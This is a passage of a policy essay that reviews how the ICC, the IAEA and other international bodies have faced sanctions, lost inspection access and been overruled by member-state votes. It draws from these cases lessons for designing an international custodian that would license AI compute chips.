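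Pressure would be hardest to see in cases that the prosecutors never bring. Middle East Eye reported in 2025, citing anonymous sources, that the two deputy prosecutors had finished applications for warrants against two more Israeli ministers but had not filed them because of the threat of sanctions. Prosecutors can file such applications in secret, so outsiders cannot easily check the report. A compute keyholder could yield to pressure just as quietly by repeatedly asking an applicant for more documents until the old license expired.

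Khan's departure is not good evidence either way. He went on leave in May 2025 during an investigation into alleged sexual misconduct and left office in July 2026.

### Russia, Israel and the UN's American staff

Russia has used criminal law against the same court. Its judges issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, and Russian investigators opened cases against Khan and the judges within days. In November 2024 Russian authorities ordered the arrest of Haykel Ben Mahfoudh, a Tunisian judge who had helped issue warrants for a former Russian defense minister and the chief of the general staff. In December 2025 a Moscow court convicted Khan and eight judges in their absence and sentenced them to up to 15 years in prison.

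The International Criminal Court did not withdraw the warrant for Putin. The officials must avoid Russia and any country that might hand them over, but a Russian conviction does not cut them off from Dutch banks. American sanctions disrupt daily life more because so many banks and software companies depend on the United States. Both countries have targeted Judge Tomoko Akane. Russia put her on its wanted list in 2023 for her part in the Putin warrant, and the United States sanctioned her in 2026.

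Some pressure is covert and never appears on a public sanctions list. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that Yossi Cohen, while head of the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad, had secretly met Fatou Bensouda, then prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, several times when she was considering an investigation in the Palestinian territories. He reportedly hinted at danger to her and her family. Israel denied the allegations. Bensouda opened the investigation in March 2021.

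The American loyalty checks of the 1950s show how a government can put pressure on its own nationals at an international organization. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury questioned Americans on the UN staff about communism. The Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, dismissed some of those who had invoked their constitutional right not to answer. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of all American UN employees, and Lie let the FBI fingerprint and interview staff inside the headquarters.

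The UN's Administrative Tribunal ruled for eleven of the dismissed employees that year. The United States objected to paying their compensation, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly had no right to refuse payment. The United States kept screening American applicants until a federal court ruled against the practice in 1986. For a compute custodian, the most worrying part is that Lie gave way to the host country even though the UN Charter barred him from taking instructions from any government.

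### Stopping a keyholder from signing, or forcing a signature

Personal sanctions alone would probably not stop an official from signing an authorization. The judges on the American sanctions list continued to hear cases, and a keyholder needs only a signing device, power and a connection to the chips. But if the device, the network or the staff's email came from a company that had to obey the sanctions, the keyholder could lose access, as Khan lost access to his email. If keyholders had to meet in one place to sign, the host country could stop them by refusing visas.

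Replacing a keyholder can be slow. The ICC's *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election* sets the vote for a new prosecutor in December 2027, 17 months after Khan left. Chips with three-month licenses would need at least five renewals in that time. A treaty could name deputies in advance, but a hostile government would then know whom to sanction next. At the ICC, both deputy prosecutors were under sanctions before the prosecutor's post became vacant.

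Forcing an official to sign is harder than stopping one from signing, because signing leaves a record. A government could still offer to lift sanctions in exchange for one approval, or threaten an official's relatives. At every renewal, the keyholder would have to decide whether to give in, whereas a judge's warrant stays in force until the court withdraws it. Judges also publish reasons and face appeals. A treaty could require the same of keyholders, though this would slow their decisions somewhat.

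Spreading keys among officials of different nationalities would help against a home government that prosecutes or screens its own citizens, and would keep a single host country from arresting all the keyholders or seizing all the devices. It would do much less against financial sanctions. The 13 ICC officials on the American list come from 12 countries, several of them close allies of the United States. The officials' nationalities did not protect them because they all needed banks and software companies that fear the US Treasury.

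If four of five keyholders must sign an approval, preventing two from signing would block it. That is a smaller share than the nine of 18 judges whom the United States sanctioned in 14 months. In December 2025, the United States singled out officials who had voted against it. Some signature schemes can prevent this by hiding which officials took part, but a government could respond by sanctioning all five keyholders or the whole organization.

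Governments that held keys themselves would be less exposed, since a minister whose credit card stops working still has a state behind him.

A compute custodian could be better protected from American sanctions than the ICC. The United States loses little if the court stops working, but it hosts most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. If those chips stopped when their licenses expired, sanctions that barred American companies from dealing with the custodian would shut down the companies' own data centers, unless the Treasury made an exception. This deterrent would not work if the chips kept running without a signature, or if engineers found a way around the locks. It would also not protect a keyholder whom the United States punished personally without restricting the custodian's business with American companies.

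## The record of the IAEA's nuclear inspectors under pressure from member states

Governments have hidden buildings from IAEA inspectors, shut them out, and gone to war despite their reports. They have rarely targeted the inspectors' bank accounts, as the United States did with the judges in The Hague. The inspectors' work is based on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and let the agency check their nuclear material. Inspections can fail because inspectors report something untrue, a government stops them from looking, or other governments ignore an accurate report. Since 1991, the agency's findings have been much more reliable than its access to sites or its influence on governments' decisions.

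### The program that inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors visited it twice a year. Thome (1992), a former member of the agency's Iraq team, recalled that the agency knew little about the country beyond what it learned on those visits. Inspectors measured the material Iraq declared and did not search for anything else. Meanwhile, Iraq ran a secret weapons program for about a decade, partly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research center the inspectors were already visiting. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, blamed a general belief that NPT members would keep their promises. Governments did not have to pressure the inspectors to keep quiet, because they had already agreed to narrow inspection rules.

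After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA new authority as part of the ceasefire. The agency could have access to any site, document or person in Iraq, and was told to find and eliminate the country's nuclear weapons program. An IAEA report from that year describes Iraqis removing material from a site after the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved. Photographs of the removal helped convince the team that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In September 1991, Iraqi forces kept 44 inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the inspectors would not give back documents. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq denied any weapons work until the seventh inspection, in October.

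The inspectors won these disputes because Iraq had just lost a war and the Security Council was united against it. By early 1994 they had removed all the weapons-usable material and destroyed the program's special equipment and buildings, which the Council had expected to take 45 days.

The agency then reformed its inspections everywhere. Inspectors began wiping surfaces to collect microscopic particles, studying satellite images, and accepting intelligence from member states. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that requires a state to declare more and open more places to inspectors. Signing it is voluntary, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the most worrying states can therefore decline the most intrusive inspections. An AI treaty that let inspectors visit only declared data centers would have the same weakness as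 the agency's inspections in the 1980s.

### North Korea's refusal of a special inspection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It told the inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel once, in 1990. The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the separation. Hans Blix, then the Director General, told the Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993) that the two were like gloves that didn't match. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and had not declared all of it, but they could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

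Blix also described satellite pictures that the United States had supplied. Two agency officials had visited a building that appeared to have one storey and contained military equipment. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping. At another site, workers had put earth over what looked like a waste store, erased the road to it and planted trees.

The agency first asked for an informal visit. On 9 February 1993 it demanded a special inspection, a power it had never used against an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both sites were military. It then cited a military exercise in South Korea, and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. A week later the agency offered to protect any military secrets at the two sites, according to another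 IAEA document.

Blix had warned the Council that inspectors needed its backing when a state resisted them, but they got little. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records that the Council called on North Korea to cooperate in May 1993 and again in March 1994. Two months after the second appeal, North Korea unloaded its reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer reconstruct how the fuel had been used. The Board suspended most technical assistance to North Korea, which resigned from the agency. That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, but 17 rounds of talks did not get them the access they needed to check the original declaration. North Korea cut the agency's seals and expelled the inspectors in December 2002, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

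The inspectors' evidence was persuasive because they compared physical quantities that had to agree. An AI inspector could similarly compare a data center's electricity use with the computing its operator reported, but this would not show what a model trained there could do.

### Contradicting the United States over Iraq

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and did not return until November 2002. Baute recalled that without inspections, people accepted even the most pessimistic speculation as true. By the time the inspectors returned, the American government was saying that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. It claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger and had ordered aluminum tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium.

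Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, rejected both claims before the Security Council on 7 March 2003. VOA reported that the agency had compared the Niger documents with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that they were "not authentic". ElBaradei was also contradicting President George W. Bush, who had used another of the rejected claims in two major speeches, according to Warrick (2003) in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*. ElBaradei said that inspectors had found no sign of a revived program but needed more time to finish. Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. The inspectors left on 17 March, according to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*, and the invasion began that week.

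An American-led search after the invasion found no revived program either. Because the searchers had every reason to hope they would find one, this is the best available evidence that IAEA staff can withstand a great power. Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, thought its 137 member states had protected it, since no single political agenda could dominate. He also recommended mixing nationalities and having more than one expert in each sensitive field. But Baute was defending his own office, and he acknowledged that success also depended on the Security Council's support and the inspected state's cooperation. The United States also had limited reason to force the inspectors to give in, because it could invade without their agreement.

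### Iran from discovery to referral, 2002–2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. ElBaradei reported in November 2003 that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years, but said he had no evidence so far that the work was for weapons. American officials attacked that conclusion and wanted the Board to report Iran to the Security Council immediately. Britain, France and Germany preferred to negotiate, and Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, so the Board put off reporting Iran.

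After Iran restarted part of its nuclear program, the IAEA Board of Governors found it in non-compliance in September 2005. The Board voted 27 to 3 in February 2006 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China in favor. Iran immediately stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had been following voluntarily.

The Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in July 2006 and imposed sanctions that December. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) concludes that Iran ignored most of what the Council required between 2006 and 2010. Wasil nevertheless credits the sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran cut back its program and accepted closer inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following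 year.

### Iran's rejection of inspectors and the attacks of June 2025

A state may reject individual inspectors without giving a reason. In September 2023 Iran used this right against several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists. *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (Davenport, 2023) reports that Director General Rafael Grossi called the move "unprecedented" and a very serious blow. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization said the inspectors had political agendas. The Board took no action at its November meeting. The rejections weakened the inspections, but Iran's agreement allowed them. If a compute treaty contained a similar clause, a government could turn away the reviewers most likely to notice a false description of a training run.

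In November 2023 Iran had 128 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms, enough, according to Grossi, for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran had still not credibly explained the uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost 20 years.

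Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). The United States joined nine days later. Israel had prepared the attack for months, so the Board's vote is unlikely to have caused it, but the vote gave the attackers an official finding to cite. During the war, Grossi told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, which weakened the attackers' case. Iranian officials complained that he should have said so sooner.

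The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. Inspectors were due to visit a fourth, at Isfahan, on the day the strikes began. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know that plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

### Four resolutions and a second referral

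Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in late June 2025. It cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo that September on how to restart inspections. By 19 November, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). Iran had also not reported what had happened to its enriched uranium.

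The Board demanded that information the next day, and Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement void. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The Board repeated its demands in June. In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, 15 months after the finding of non-compliance.

| Board resolution | For | Against | Abstentions |
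|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025: finds Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025: demands information on the uranium and the bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026: repeats the demands for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026: reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China voted against all four resolutions. The Board had the same 35 members from November 2025 to September 2026, so support rose because governments that had abstained changed their position. Under the OPCW council's rule, which requires two thirds of all members, even the September resolution would have failed by one vote.

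In their joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), the four Western sponsors of Iran's referral to the UN Security Council said the IAEA's Board had shown "patience and prudence" by waiting. Russia, China and Iran replied that the referral had no legal basis and politicized a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) describes new sanctions as unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

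The old sanctions had already returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany used an unusual clause in the Security Council resolution endorsing the 2015 deal. If a participant in the deal complained that Iran had broken it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block only continued sanctions relief. The drafters had dealt with deadlock by deciding in advance what would happen if the Council could not agree, as the designers of an operating license must also do. Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions legally returned.

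Grossi told the Board in September 2026 that the agency had been "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at Iran's declared facilities, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Three days after the referral, inspectors began a visit to the undamaged Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. Grossi again asked for full access in his address to the Security Council on 27 October (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

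The position had hardly changed when the Board met in November. Iran had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The agency inspected only Bushehr that quarter. Its guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but inspectors had not seen Iran's for 17 months.

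### Charges of bias and leaked information

One of Iran's complaints is that the attacks, not its own conduct, made normal inspections impossible. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board this in 2025 (*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). A year later, he said that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The agency and the Western governments answer that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors' return. Grossi adds that inspectors have kept working in Ukraine throughout the war. The European Union insists in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

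These replies deal with the inspectors' safety, but Iran also worries about the safety of whatever they might find. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and then sponsored resolutions demanding to know where the surviving uranium is. Its three co-sponsors have tried to distance themselves from the bombing, telling the Board in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026) that they had not taken part in the strikes.

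Iran also says the agency would pass its secrets to the countries that attacked it. Iran raised confidentiality again in November 2026, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the Iranian nuclear program. The attackers didn't need a leak to find the main sites they bombed, which had been publicly known for years, but a leak could have told them about the equipment inside. Iran's fear has a precedent in UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's non-nuclear weapons programs. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

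The IAEA's leaders have not always been impartial among its member states. An American diplomatic cable from October 2009, later published by WikiLeaks, reported that Yukiya Amano, who was about to succeed ElBaradei, had assured the Americans that he was on their side on every key strategic decision, including Iran. By contrast, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, argued that the agency's leaders hesitated to examine suspicious Iranian activity because they feared that new evidence might destroy the 2015 nuclear deal (FDD 2019).

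Checking the agency's findings against later evidence is a better test of its neutrality than whether both sides criticized it. It could have drawn criticism from both by favoring Washington in one period and Tehran in another.

### Honest findings, lost access, uneven action

| Episode | Findings | Access | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Missed the program | Declared sites only | Nothing |
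| Iraq, 1991–1998 | Largely accurate | Very broad | Ordered the program destroyed |
| North Korea, 1993 | Well supported | Refused at two sites | Appealed for cooperation, then negotiated a freeze |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Accurate | Good until the war | Invaded anyway |
| Iran, 2002–2006 | Exposed years of concealment | Partial | Imposed sanctions |
| Iran, 2023–2026 | Non-compliance, then unable to verify | Lost at the bombed sites | Attacked, restored old sanctions, made a second referral |

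The IAEA inspects dozens of countries without public dispute, so inspections break down less often than the famous cases suggest. But those cases are the most relevant to a custodian of AI compute authorization, because in them a government badly wanted a different finding.

Later evidence did not show in any of these cases that inspectors had invented a violation or hidden one they had found. They may still have chosen not to ask some questions, which outsiders would find hard to detect. The agency had a motive to avoid such questions, because its findings repeatedly led states to restrict its access. North Korea restricted inspectors after the Board's 1993 decision, and Iran dropped the Additional Protocol after the 2006 referral and the Cairo agreement after the November 2025 resolution. An inspectorate may therefore be tempted to soften a report to keep its cameras running, as FDD suspected.

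Governments' reactions to the inspectors' findings depended more on the great powers' interests than on the quality of the evidence. The well-supported finding on North Korea brought appeals for cooperation, and ElBaradei's accurate finding on Iraq did not prevent a war.

### Lessons drawn for AI

Wasil and colleagues examined the IAEA and four other security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). In a later essay, Wasil expects compliance with any AI agreement to rise and fall as governments change, as happened with the Iran deal. He thinks an agreement could still succeed if it restrained dangerous projects until a joint international laboratory learned how to build advanced AI safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. On this view, a keyholder would not have to last forever, but the treaty would need to specify what the chips should do if the treaty collapsed before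 the research was finished.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* while Iran was under attack. He argues that an AI agency would need access to the largest data centers and credibility with almost every government. He thinks the IAEA largely had comparable access and credibility in Iran, and that nobody seriously doubted its main conclusions, yet the war happened. He concludes that an AI agency might be necessary for some purposes but could not settle a conflict with a state that did not want to follow the rules.

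Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure enrichment on a large scale, but they could not establish whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb. An AI agency could probably watch the ten largest data centers, but it would have much more trouble watching the largest thousand or noticing that a company had disabled an important safety feature. He is more hopeful about tracking chips, because so few companies can make them, and he suggests that AI systems might eventually help with auditing.

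AI may also leave less time to respond than a nuclear program does. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, to give diplomats time to respond. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or less, though he is not certain. If he is right, even a weekly license could expire too late to stop them.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. Krawec instead reviewed 24 of the agency's verification tools and looked for an equivalent of each in AI development and in compute. The review considered how technically hard each would be, whether it needed international cooperation, who would support it, and how soon it could start. Three worked examples received different overall ratings:

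| IAEA tool | Proposed AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, updated twice a day | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond a state's legal duties | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incidents and safety-test results | Medium |
| Itemized list of all nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of all hardware in a data center | Low |

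The hardware list received a low rating mainly because no international body exists that could demand it. If states created a compute custodian, that obstacle would disappear, and the list would be one of the first things its staff needed. They could compare it with sales records and license requests to find missing chips. Krawec stresses this kind of cross-checking, which the IAEA does by comparing states' declarations, inspectors' measurements and information from other sources.

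The agency's methods would work less well for judging what an AI model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the IAEA bases its conclusions on measurable quantities of material, and that there is no equivalent quantity for AI capabilities.

### What would change if the inspectors held a key

The IAEA's record gives some reason to expect that a custodian's technical staff could report unwelcome facts, for example that a company from a powerful member state had lied about a training run. It gives much less evidence about whether they would refuse to sign an authorization, because ElBaradei could embarrass the United States in 2003 but had no power to stop it from invading Iraq.

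A keyholder might keep its access more easily than the IAEA has. If a state's chips stopped working when their licenses expired, the state would still need new licenses after expelling the keyholder's staff. Iran, by contrast, could shut out inspectors and keep using any equipment that had survived the bombing, and North Korea restarted its reactor after expelling inspectors.

Inspectors, unlike keyholders, can also report that they do not know. Grossi could tell the Board each quarter that the agency could not verify Iran's uranium, while governments debated what to do. A keyholder who could not verify a data center would still have to sign or let the license lapse.

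If Iran had depended on such licenses in June 2025 and had shut out the custodian's staff after the strikes, renewing the licenses would have meant approving computers that nobody had checked. Refusing would have shut down the data centers of a country that had just been bombed, to the benefit of its attackers. Even if the treaty allowed limited use of chips whose licenses had not been renewed, the attackers would have had a strong interest in pressing for a full refusal, because it could stop Iran's computing without further bombing.

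## Voting records where majorities overruled great powers

If a custodian's staff referred a decision as hard as renewing Iran's licenses to the member states, each state would probably have one vote, as in most international organizations. This rule treats states as legal equals and encourages small countries to join treaties they might otherwise ignore. But the United States and China, which have most of the world's known frontier computing power, would have only about 1% of the votes in an assembly of 193 states. A hundred governments with no frontier data centers could order the custodian to stop signing licenses for both. Those governments would have a fair argument, since an AI disaster might harm them too, but they would lose little from a shutdown.

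A great power that loses a vote often says its opponents have captured the organization. One test of that claim is whether the treaty lets a majority decide the matter and whether the majority followed the treaty's procedure for that kind of decision.

### Israel's credentials at the IAEA, 1982

In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor that was under IAEA safeguards. The agency's General Conference condemned the attack that year by 51 votes to 8, with 27 abstentions, according to the IAEA, and cut off technical assistance to Israel. It also agreed to consider the following year whether to suspend Israel's membership rights.

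That vote took place on the morning of 24 September 1982. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983) gives the result as 43 in favor, 27 against and 16 abstaining. Suspension needed two thirds of the votes cast, or 47, so it failed by four votes.

In the afternoon the Conference reached a routine item, the credentials that show who may speak for each government. Iraq proposed accepting all of them except Israel's, because Israel claimed to represent territory it had annexed. The proposal needed only a simple majority. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983), the vote was 40 to 40, and the president declared the proposal lost. Madagascar's delegate then said that he had been present and wanted to vote yes. The head of the agency's legal division advised counting the late vote, arguing that a state should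 not lose its vote over a defect of form. The president agreed, and an American appeal against his ruling failed by 37 to 40. Iraq's proposal passed by 41 to 40, and the amended resolution by 41 to 39. The American, British and Italian delegations left the hall.

Iraq argued that Israel had attacked the safeguards system itself, and that the Statute requires the agency to act in line with the UN's purposes. Denmark objected that the Conference had in effect suspended a member by a simple majority when the Statute required two thirds. This objection is hard to answer, because the same Conference had refused to suspend Israel a few hours earlier. Of all the votes here, this one comes closest to capture. The result also depended on the advice of a member of the secretariat, who might have faced as much pressure as a keyholder would if anyone had foreseen the tie.

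The vote had little practical effect. Israel had taken part in the conference until about its last hour and remained a member, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency*. The United States nevertheless suspended its participation and payments. The US State Department's *IG on IAEA Reassessment*, a confidential memo from November 1982, describes the aim as changing the attitude of the secretariat and of most member states. Critics in Washington thought the walkout had backfired. American laboratories did much of the research on better inspection methods, and a congressional source warned that their teams would break up without new funding by April. President Reagan ended the boycott in February 1983, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (5)* (1983).

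The threat of another boycott may have worked better than the critics expected. In October 1982 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, rejected a similar move against Israel. JTA's *State Department Pleased That ITU Rejected Move to Suspend Israel* (1982) reports that the American Secretary of State had threatened that the United States would walk out and withdraw funds. When Iran challenged Israel's credentials at the IAEA a year later, the American delegate again promised to suspend participation. The Conference voted 52 to 24 to take no action on the challenge, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Fifty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1984). But that motion, proposed by the Nordic countries, let governments avoid a direct vote on Israel, and Egypt and Nigeria said they supported it on purely procedural grounds. The records do not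 show how much the American threat affected the result and how much the easier question did.

### UNESCO and the world's news, 1984

The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organization, at the end of 1984. Developing countries had complained since the 1970s that a few Western agencies supplied most of the world's international news. They wanted a "New World Information and Communication Order" with more balanced coverage and more support for their own media. The Soviet bloc backed them. American officials and publishers feared that governments would use the plan as an excuse to license journalists and censor reports. They also complained about hostility to free markets at UNESCO and about its growing budget, a quarter of which the United States paid.

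No single lost vote caused the United States to leave UNESCO. Members adopted the organization's main declaration on the mass media by consensus in 1978, after Western negotiators had softened it. Communication was also part of UNESCO's constitutional mandate, which includes promoting the free flow of ideas. This is therefore hard to call capture, although the Americans had reason to think that the majority and the secretariat would keep returning to the media program. Britain and Singapore left a year after the United States. UNESCO had largely dropped the program by the end of the 1980s, but the United States did not rejoin until 2003.

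### The telecommunications treaty of 2012

In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. *WCIT*, an account by the European digital rights group EDRi, reports that the ITU's Secretary-General had repeatedly said the treaty was not about the internet. Many Western governments did not believe this. CDT's *WCIT Watch Day 11* reports that they objected to clauses on spam and network security and to a resolution on the ITU's future role in internet policy.

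After more than a week of stalemate, Iran called for a vote on whether states had a right of access to international networks. IP-Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote On Internet Governance Resolution* (2012) says the vote ended the debate and the chance of broad agreement. Of 144 eligible delegations, 89 signed the treaty and 55 did not. The Hindu's *89 countries sign treaty, while nearly 50 refuse* reports that mainly African countries had led the majority, with support from China, Russia and most Arab states. India backed the text in the sudden vote but then hesitated to sign. Kenya did not sign either, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries.

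Governments had called the conference to revise the treaty, and a majority revised it, so this looks like ordinary use of the organization. The losing states complained that the majority had stretched a telecommunications treaty toward control of the internet. However, a state that refused to sign could keep to the old rules. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment company Cisco, add that such a state could still join later.

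Locked chips would make this kind of split much harder to manage. If 89 states adopted new rules and 55 kept the old ones, the custodian would have to keep signing licenses under both sets of rules or let the dissenters' licenses expire.

### Naming the users of chemical weapons, 2018

From 2015 to 2017, a joint UN-OPCW team identified who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. Oman Observer's *OPCW can now identify users of toxic arms* reports that Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council.

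Eleven governments responded by calling a special session of the OPCW's Conference, where Russia had no veto. Britain proposed that the OPCW's secretariat identify the attackers. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records five attempts to amend the proposal, none of which won more than 23 votes. On 27 June 2018 the proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, exceeding two thirds of the votes cast (71). SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, counts another 26 states as abstaining.

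Under the OPCW's decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the secretariat reports who was responsible but does not punish them. The decision relies on clauses that let the Conference decide any matter within the convention's scope and review whether members are complying. Russia's delegate rejected this reading in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), arguing that no OPCW body had a mandate to assign blame, that only an amendment could create one, and that attribution was part of the Security Council's exclusive power to coerce states.

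Russia's reading would have preserved its veto, because a single negative vote defeats an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that does not make the reading wrong. China, India and South Africa also voted against the British proposal, so the objection had support well beyond Syria's closest allies. Still, the majority followed the normal rule for important decisions, and the vote concerned the subject the treaty was written to deal with. The majority used broad powers aggressively, but its decision is much easier to defend than the credentials vote of 1982.

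A compute treaty with equally broad clauses could surprise its members in the same way. A state might join believing that the keyholder could refuse only training runs above a fixed size. Two thirds of the voting members could later decide that the keyholder should also judge what the finished models can do.

After the vote, a Russian minister said the OPCW's future was in doubt, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy*. That November, Russia and Iran forced the first budget vote in the OPCW's history to try to block funding for the new work. They lost 99 to 27, according to Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding*, and Russia stayed in the organization.

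### Russia's lost council seats

A majority can also keep a great power off an organization's governing board. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia lost its seat on the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for air travel. It tried to return in September 2025 but received 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to Gulf Daily News' *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke*.

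Russia suffered two more defeats in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026) reports that Russia got 72 votes for the ITU's council, while the region's five seats went to Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania. Eight days later, Russia failed to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council for the fourth time in a row. Poland won 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to Pressorg24's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*.

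Russia did worst at the organization that oversees the chemical weapons ban, which Ukraine accuses Russia of breaking. Ukraine's foreign minister said that a state that systematically violates the ban cannot oversee it. The comparison between votes is rough because Russia faced different rivals each time. Diplomats quoted in *Russia hopes to reduce its isolation by getting posts at UN* (Farge, 2026) also saw a growing unwillingness to oppose Moscow in public, so opposition to Russia is not hardening uniformly.

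Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with shared military and political interests had taken more than a third of the seats on the Executive Council, according to a report by the Russian state outlet Vesti (Telyashev, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). He also said the voting formula was unfair because it in effect made Russia and its supporters vote for their opponents. If he counted correctly, the group has at least 14 of the 41 seats, enough to block any important decision by voting together, though Tarabrin did not show that its members always do.

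Members are free to reject a candidate they distrust, but the drafters of these treaties also wanted the main industrial countries on the councils. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Eastern Europe's five council members should "as a rule" include the state with the region's most significant chemical industry. The aviation council reserves one group of seats for states of chief importance in air transport, and Russia lost one of those seats. If a compute council were elected the same way, voters angry about a war could exclude the United States or China from decisions about their own data centers. Designated seats like those on the IAEA's Board would make this less likely.

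### Comply, stop cooperating or leave

Russia has mostly responded to losing votes in the mildest way available, by remaining a member of the OPCW and the aviation organization, disputing the results and running again. The United States stopped cooperating with the IAEA for five months and left UNESCO altogether. The states that refused to sign in Dubai rejected only that one treaty.

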